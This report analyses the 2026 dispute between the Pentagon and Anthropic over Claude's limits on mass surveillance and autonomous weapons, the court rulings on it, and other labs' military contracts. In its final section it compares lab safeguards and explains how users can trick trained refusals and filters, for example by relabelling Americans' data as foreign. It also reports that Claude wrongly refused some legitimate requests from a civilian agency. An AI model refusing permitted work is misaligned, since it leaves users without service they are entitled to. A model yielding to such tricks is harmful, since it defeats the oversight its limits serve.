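In November the Senate committee released its own bill, which moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular spending. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as the main beneficiaries and does not mention any money for the AI infrastructure. The bill's total was almost the same as the Pentagon's regular request, which left little room to add another $46 billion.

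The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets out the senators' objections. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 package, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. Reconciliation programmes also gain nothing from the stopgap laws that keep annual spending going when Congress misses its deadline. And a single large payment does not give companies the steady orders they need before they will invest in new factories.

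| Stage | Date | The $46 billion for AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | April 2026 | All of it, through reconciliation |
| Recommended | November 2026 | No AI infrastructure among the priorities reported from the Senate committee's bill |
| Enacted | By mid-November 2026 | Nothing |

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) marked the 15 November text of the Senate bill as a draft for the meeting at which members would amend it and vote. The full Senate still had to pass the bill and agree on a final version with the House. The AI Arsenal remained a proposal until Congress passed a reconciliation package or added the money to another bill.

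The Pentagon's difficulty came from a dispute over who controls the money, not from disagreement over foreign threats. The committee listed China first among adversaries and called its own bill the largest annual investment in defence in American history, adjusted for inflation. As Friedberg found in the Cold War, a divided government can accept a danger and still refuse the means the executive proposes. But these senators wanted spending to go through their own committee and were not trying to keep the state small, so institutional self-interest explains their resistance at least as well as anti-statism does.

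### Private data centres on Army bases

The Army has a cheaper way to attract computing power, because it owns a great deal of land and AI companies are short of sites with enough electricity. By June 2026 its call for ideas from industry had drawn 200 proposals, and it was going ahead with data centres (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). In November it offered developers land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Tooele Army Depot, as part of a programme that seeks private investment for military facilities.

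Private companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations could bid for long-term leases, but the Army said it would not consider proposals for a data centre without a power plant. Wilkins quotes the Army describing the projects as commercial.

| | AI Arsenal | Data centres on Army bases |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for construction | The Pentagon, if Congress provides the money | The developer and its investors |
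| Who owns the computers | Mainly the government | Probably the developer or its customers, depending on the lease |
| What the military gets | Its own machines for secret work | Payment for the land, and possibly electricity or reserved computing power |

The general law on leasing military land requires payment of at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. A developer could pay partly by repairing buildings or by supplying the base with electricity, which would help the base keep working if the public grid failed. The published offer, as Wilkins describes it, does not guarantee the Army any use of the computers. The Army would have to negotiate for that in each lease, or buy computing time like any other customer.

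A developer does not need the AI Arsenal money from Congress, so these leases could go ahead even if the request fails. They would also make private data centres dependent on the Army as landlord, because it would control the surrounding land and could restrict who entered the base. The Army's bargaining power would be greatest before a developer signed. A lease that guaranteed it part of the computing power in an emergency would give it a lasting claim on private machines and much more influence over the companies using them than a lease that only required rent.

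## The Pentagon against Anthropic, January to December 2026

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the American government's classified networks, according to National Law Review. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic from defence work under two laws that Congress wrote to guard against sabotage. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down the exclusion under the first law, and another had upheld it under the second.

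### Claude in military use

The Pentagon already used Claude, and in March 2025 it gained access through Anthropic's partners to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that the Pentagon trusted the company at that stage. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support top-secret projects. Officials approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, a month before the Pentagon's $200 million award.

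By January 2026, Anthropic's special terms for the military allowed analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It delivered a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested before using it. From then on, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

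In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. The Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which press accounts took to be the Maduro raid. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found that the Pentagon's records did not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. The Pentagon identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told officials that Anthropic did not object to it.

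In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, the United States relied heavily on Claude for targeting, mainly through the Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. The newspaper credits Claude with enabling strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had probably chosen many of those targets before the war, so the number is a poor measure of what the model added. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" but said that people made the final decisions. If so, the strikes did not breach Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare.

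### The two limits

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to every AI supplier in his January memorandum. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email from 4 December to 4 March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

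Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement on 26 February he gave the example of purchased data. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but a government agency can often buy similar records from a data broker without one. An agency would once have needed an enormous staff to make sense of such records for a whole population, but a model could combine the movements, web browsing and contacts of millions of people into a profile of each person. Every step might be legal, in which case an "any lawful use" clause would permit the result.

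Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. It did not think Claude could yet choose and attack targets reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. Better models might eventually remove this objection, but would make the surveillance problem worse. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this leaves much to interpretation, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

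Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose, which made the immediate practical disagreement look small. But Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract that would also bind later officials, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to set any limit beyond the law.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

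A limit in a contract is weaker than a veto, because the Pentagon can use another company's model for the prohibited task. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But a replacement takes time to install and test, and Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". A supplier's refusal may therefore work much like a veto for a commander who has no alternative that day.

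The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on a model that might refuse an order. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. No officer facing incoming missiles would want to wait for that call. By his account, though, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions, even as it demanded control over them. The Pentagon's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. The case shows that safety training can block a legitimate government user by mistake, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

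### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court.

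The Pentagon's threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that its model was too dangerous to use, while the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that the country could not do without it. Only the act would have given the Pentagon control of the model, because the designation could punish Anthropic for refusing but could not force it to comply. The Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court has decided whether it can be used to force a lab to remove its limits.

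Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told everyone who did business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

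Civilian agencies began to comply the same day, although the dispute was over military contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended its access to Claude. The Treasury and the State Department cancelled or removed Anthropic's products over the following days.

The Pentagon produced its reasons one working day after the announcement, in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on Monday 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the military to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by about 1 September. Contractors had to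 stop using them in their work for the Pentagon.

### Why the ban threatened more than a contract

Losing its Pentagon contract would have done Anthropic little financial harm. In February the company reported that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The table compares this with the value of the contract and with the smallest loss consistent with Anthropic's estimate of what the full ban would cost.

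| | Amount | Share of the $14 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the Pentagon contract | $200 million over two years | 1.4% |
| The same ceiling, averaged over a year | $100 million | 0.7% |
| Loss of 2026 revenue under the full ban ("multiple billions") | At least $2 billion | At least 14% |

The ban put pressure on Anthropic through companies that did business with both it and the Pentagon. Suppose a manufacturer earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $5 million for software that its civilian division uses. Hegseth's order would force it to give up one or the other, and it would obviously keep the Pentagon. Anthropic would then lose $5 million in civilian revenue. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic much of its computing power, also sell to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose too, and without their computers Anthropic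 could hardly have served its other customers.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a high estimate of its losses, and its business grew rapidly later in the year. But Judge Lin gave that growth little weight, because her injunction had blocked the widest part of the ban from 26 March. The later figures therefore show that Anthropic could withstand the narrower ban that remained, but they are much weaker evidence of what Hegseth's original order would have done.

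The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, but the order had already put pressure on the company for almost four weeks. Law firms had told clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have enforced the order informally by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

### Two laws with different wording

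Hegseth's formal designations on 3 March used two laws, which have similar purposes but differ in several important words.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision of a defence act that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
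| What they might do it to | A national security system, such as one for intelligence or military command | Information technology products that the law covers |
| The harm | They "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | They "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works |
| Milder alternatives | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and explain why to Congress | The secretary must also find that none is reasonably available |
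| Warning to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | The supplier can normally reply first, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | A federal appeals court, in this case the D.C. Circuit in Washington |

A lab might train a model to refuse to launch an attack without human approval, and tell the Pentagon so. Section 3252 applies only if an adversary might subvert the Pentagon's systems, and a supplier that openly states what its product will not do is hard to describe that way. Under section 4713, the lab is certainly "any person", its training affects how the model works, and a refusal denies the user a function, so whether the training fits the definition depends on the word "manipulate". It fits if the word means simply to shape or control, but not if it means to do so deceptively, as the nearby words "sabotage"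 and "maliciously" suggest.

When Congress passed the older law, it worried that the global electronics industry might let hostile code into American weapons and networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Foreign rivalry helps explain why Hegseth had such powers, but it explains less well why he used them against an American lab. The passages Judge Lin quoted from Michael's memo are mainly about Anthropic itself: the danger that it might disable Claude or build in hidden flaws, the contract terms it wanted and its public statements. The war that began the day after the ban was with Iran, which is not a great power.

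### Judge Lin rules for Anthropic

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Its case in San Francisco concerned the designation under section 3252 and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* suspended all three on 26 March. It still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier by ordinary means.

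In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin decided that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She wrote that the law concerned covert acts and hacking, and that a company did not become an adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on its terms. She found no evidence for the danger that Michael had put first in his memo. The government's lawyers no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but argued that it might "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

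The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss milder alternatives. Lin concluded that officials had decided on the result before writing the justification.

Lin went further on free speech, where she thought the officials' timing and language showed retaliation. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions, though they may drop it as a supplier for other reasons. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also held that the government had violated due process by giving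 Anthropic no chance to answer the accusations before acting.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump's order violated the constitutional separation of powers, and she ruled in favour of a few agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary measures.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, dwelt on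 how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Every lab's models are unpredictable in this way, so this alone was a reason to distrust all of them.

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that section 4713 concerned the effect on the product, whatever the supplier's motive.

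The two courts also looked at different parts of Anthropic's conduct. Lin treated the limits as contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce once the Pentagon had the model. Katsas and Rao looked at what Anthropic did before delivery, when it could train a model to refuse. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also cited earlier cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Their reasoning follows the Pentagon's reliability argument, which is stronger than the claim about sabotage because nobody disputes that labs train their models to refuse some requests.

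The majority also accepted that no milder measure was available. In its view, Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude, and the start of the Iran war justified acting before Anthropic had replied. The judges were sceptical of Anthropic's complaint that the designation had damaged its reputation, because the company's reported value had since risen above $900 billion.

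Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should be read in light of the hostile acts listed before it, and so cover only deceptive or subversive conduct. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers for not paying their bills, and could therefore "deny" the government a function. The secretary would still have to find that excluding such a company was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority reviewed those findings so lightly in Anthropic's case that the requirement may give other suppliers little protection.

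The judges' backgrounds explain only part of the split. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

Both rulings can be right about the wording of the two laws, but they contradict each other on free speech because they draw opposite conclusions from much the same events. Katsas and Rao found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected the contract. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published new essays on the dangers of AI. Lin took the continuing talks as a sign that officials were punishing Anthropic in public while still hoping for a deal in private.

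Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, because he tied the designation to the contract two days before Amodei's statement of 26 February. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for treating the company as a risk. Anthropic's refusal probably started the process, and its publicity may have made the punishment harsher. Hegseth forbade contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, which an ordinary change of supplier would not have required.

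On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November.

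The Pentagon needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Anthropic out. Lin's permanent injunction protects the company from the designation under section 3252, but National Law Review advised in October that contractors still have to follow the other designation. The surviving ban covers Anthropic products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. It is unclear whether this includes, for example, a payroll program built on Claude that pays staff who work on a missile. Some companies may drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the question, which would give the ban some of the reach that Hegseth had no authority to order.

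### Replacing Claude

By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, Michael told reporters. He expected to finish by the end of the month, several weeks past the 180-day limit. The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Michael, who had led the fight with Anthropic, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no test results. Another official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home, where he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let him build AI agents or connect a model to his email, so his experience is not a fair comparison of the models either. Whatever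 the loss in quality, the Pentagon had replaced its main classified supplier in about six months, during a war. Anthropic's early lead on classified networks had given it much less bargaining power than it might have expected.

Even so, the government kept some ties with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei held talks at the White House, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic was too untrustworthy to be a supplier. Michael explained in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". Lin took the cooperation as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, while the appeals court considered it too limited to matter. The cooperation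 also suggests that a lab can keep some government business after losing a dispute over its terms if its model is useful enough.

### Anthropic's flotation and Michael's new account

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, at $83 each. The flotation valued the company at almost $2 trillion, and the shares closed up 17 per cent at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, Freedom Bunker (2026) reported. Investors were evidently willing to buy while the ban was in force. The next morning the shares fell to about $88 before the market opened, as Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. His remark may not have caused the fall, since new shares often lose some of their first gains.

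Michael described Anthropic's restrictions as broader than the two limits it had defended in February. He said its terms of service also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argued that because many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, a model they could not use for that work was a risk to the supply chain.

Anthropic's general usage policy has long contained both of those bans, but the company negotiated different terms for the military. Lin found that it had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and insisted on keeping only two. The military's reported use of Claude to select targets in Iran is also hard to reconcile with a working ban on battlefield management. If Michael was describing the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon in February, the court record contradicts him.

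He may have meant the terms for contractors. A missile manufacturer that buys the ordinary commercial version of Claude must accept the general policy, so it cannot use the model to design a warhead, whatever Anthropic has agreed with the Pentagon. That would inconvenience the defence industry, and it is a better argument than the one about sabotage. But Anthropic could have removed the problem by extending its military terms to contractors, and the manufacturer could buy another model for its weapons work.

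## How other AI labs and their staff responded in 2026

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because Anthropic's competitors accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, reached a deal for classified work a few days before the ban, and OpenAI reached one within hours of it. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. OpenAI claimed to have kept the same limits as Anthropic by other means. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google objected, but they won much less than Google's staff had in 2018.

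### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, hours before the deal, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits on military use. A source told Axios that the company wanted to keep its models in data centres, away from devices such as autonomous weapons (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). It also wanted researchers with security clearances to follow how the military used the models.

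The next day the company published OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which names three uses it would not allow:

- mass surveillance inside the United States
- directing autonomous weapons
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens

However, the contract begins by permitting the use of OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI released only a few clauses, so outsiders can check only part of what it says about the contract.

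OpenAI gave two reasons for signing the deal: the armed forces needed strong models because "potential adversaries" were adopting AI, and the company wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

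### A limit that repeats the law

OpenAI's weapons clause bars a model from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The strength of the ban therefore depends on what those rules require. The table compares the clause with a version that lacks this condition, on the assumption that no law outside the Pentagon requires human control.

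| | Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon drops the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause | Prohibited | Allowed |
| The same clause without its condition | Prohibited | Prohibited |

While the policy stands, both versions forbid the same thing, as do the Pentagon's own rules. The two versions differ only if the policy changes, which is the case Anthropic was worried about. OpenAI's clause still makes a breach of policy a breach of contract, which gives the company grounds to leave. Similarly, the clause on automated decisions covers only decisions that already need a human's approval, a much narrower limit than the one OpenAI announced.

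OpenAI said a change of policy would make no difference because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said this meant the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words do not fix the law at that date. The contract cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only to describe what the directive says about testing. Lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date write an explicit "freezing clause", and the published text contains none.

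Howard and Versweyveld, who co-founded a legal technology company, also rely on Supreme Court cases. In one from 1996, regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing competitors, and Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable" laws, and the Court read this to include laws passed later.

The case is a weaker precedent than it looks because it concerned a law that became stricter, whereas OpenAI's problem is a policy that might become looser. The Pentagon could keep to a stricter standard without breaking any law, and government contracts often require more than the law does. The Court also held the government liable for breaking its promise to the banks. The absence of a freezing clause is therefore the better argument. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with a description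 of the clauses after "all lawful use" as "window dressing".

### The surveillance amendment

OpenAI negotiated new terms with the Pentagon after complaints from staff and customers (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The amendment of 2 March bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban explicitly covers tracking people through personal data bought from companies.

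This contract term probably goes beyond existing law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Fortune (2026) that the law does not stop the government from buying such data and analysing them with AI. The Pentagon could therefore break the contract without breaking the law if it bought a city's phone location records and asked OpenAI's model to track named residents.

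The wording could allow other uses. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government purchasing, points to the word "intentionally" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. If an analyst used the same records to find everyone who met a foreign suspect, and the model produced profiles of 200 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was looking for foreigners and that the profiles were incidental. The amendment also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which may reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the structure favours the second, narrower reading, and the Pentagon would be the first to interpret the amendment.

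OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. This affirmation does not appear in either of the two new clauses OpenAI published, so it is unclear whether it binds the Pentagon. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's changing explanations that week raised more questions than they answered. The amendment did not strengthen the clause on weapons.

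### Amodei's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei wrote a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff, which the technology news site The Information published on 4 March. He dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a person will check its answer before someone fires a weapon, or whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, and that a user can often get past a refusal by lying about the data.

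Palantir had offered both labs software that would supposedly block forbidden uses. Amodei thought it was meant mainly to placate unhappy employees. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company was not using Palantir for its Pentagon work.

Amodei also said that the Pentagon made a late offer to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused because this was the use it feared most. If his account is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something similar a few days later. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's qualified wording easier to accept, or it may have needed a willing supplier more after banning Anthropic. In her letter to Hegseth of 6 July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether the Pentagon had given any other company terms that it did not offer Anthropic.

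Amodei had a competitor's reasons to disparage the deal, and he wrote the memo before the amendment. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he apologised on 5 March for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not withdraw the technical argument, which does not depend on the tone or the amendment.

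OpenAI answered that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. It suggested that Anthropic had relied mainly on its usage policy, while OpenAI would run its own filters and involve its own staff. This is a fair point about enforcement, since Anthropic could not see or stop what the military did with Claude. But OpenAI was asking the public to trust safeguards that were not yet final. Two days after the amendment, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said their terms were "still being negotiated".

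Altman also defended the Pentagon's authority on principle. "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies," he told an investors' conference, according to Gizmodo. He said in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* that Anthropic had wanted specific prohibitions, while OpenAI was content to cite the law. Yet he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution" (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). Under that promise, OpenAI would judge for itself whether to follow a lawful order, much as Anthropic had wanted to do.

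### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on networks for data classified secret or above. It first named seven companies, and Oracle joined later, according to The American Bazaar. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational use" but does not define the term or mention any limits. Officials said the technology would support combat, intelligence and office work, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the military would actually use it.

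The phrase probably covers both uses Anthropic had refused, at least in some circumstances. Warren notes that existing law leaves room for both. The word "operational" might exclude something, but the announcement gives no example.

| Company | Main contribution | What is public about its terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models | Three stated limits, and the few clauses OpenAI chose to publish |
| Google | Models | Clauses reported by The Information, with the full details classified |
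| SpaceX | xAI's models | "Any lawful use", according to press reports |
| Nvidia | Models | "Any lawful use", according to press reports |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud computing | "Any lawful use", according to press reports |
| Reflection | A start-up that had not yet released a model | "Any lawful use", according to press reports |
| Oracle | Not specified in the announcement | "Lawful operational use", according to the Pentagon |

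Curry (2026) separates models from cloud computing in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. The distinction matters because a cloud company may set limits on its own models and still host a competitor's model that has none. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they permitted lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight and asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

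Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon in the last week of April. The contract says Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". According to The Decoder, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks "should not" has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said "appropriate" oversight need not mean that a person approves each shot.

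The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google must adjust its safety settings when the government asks and help if a filter blocks a lawful request, while OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. The comparison is provisional because OpenAI published only selected parts of its contract, and other parts may weaken the published terms.

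Google is much larger than OpenAI and depended less on any one customer, so its weaker terms are surprising. It may have cared less about these limits, having dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. It also negotiated after two competitors had accepted "any lawful use" and the Pentagon had punished the one company that refused. Altman described similar pressure to his staff in March, saying he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." The New York Times reported that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way as well.

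Competition between companies therefore did much to help the Pentagon get the terms it wanted. The announcement mentioned "unprecedented emerging threats" but named no country, and it devoted more space to the need for several suppliers. The same terms may spread to civilian work. According to Tillipman, by March the General Services Administration had drafted a clause for civilian contracts that would stop a model from refusing government requests because of its supplier's policies.

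### What a lab can enforce on a classified network

A lab's promises about military use mean little if it cannot detect or prevent a breach, and its ability to do so depends mainly on who runs the computers. The lab can keep working on the system if it runs the model in a data centre that the customer connects to, but if the customer has its own copy on a closed network, the lab has handed over a finished product, as Anthropic did with Claude.

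| Safeguard | The lab runs the model | The Pentagon holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work some of the time, but users can trick the model | Stay in the copy unless the Pentagon retrains it or obtains a version without them |
| Filters that check requests and answers | The lab can update them and block a request at once | The Pentagon can switch them off if it controls the software |
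| Lab staff with security clearances | Can investigate suspicious use and change the safeguards | Can see and do only what the Pentagon allows |
| Control of updates | The lab can alter or withdraw the model | The lab can withhold the next version but cannot change the installed one |
| Logs of what users asked | The lab can search them for breaches | The Pentagon decides who may read them |

Once a lab hands a model over to a customer, trained refusals are the only safeguard that works without the customer's cooperation, and they are among the less reliable ones. The lab can keep filters, logs and staff in place only if the customer allows it. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April made this argument about networks cut off from the internet, where "trust us" would be the only protection, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified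 military work*.

OpenAI says it runs its own filters, can update them and can independently check for breaches. If the Pentagon honours this arrangement, OpenAI has more practical power than Anthropic had. The arrangement does not resolve Amodei's objection that a filter can check only what the user enters. If an analyst labels a list of Americans as foreign nationals, the filter may let the request through. Staff with security clearances could catch some of these cases if they can see where the data came from.

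OpenAI also argues that keeping its models in data centres prevents their use in fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon. A Google researcher agreed that current models are too large and slow to put inside a drone. But a model in a data centre could choose a target and send its location to a drone over a network. OpenAI's arrangement makes this less practical when the enemy jams communications, but does less to prevent it when the connection is good.

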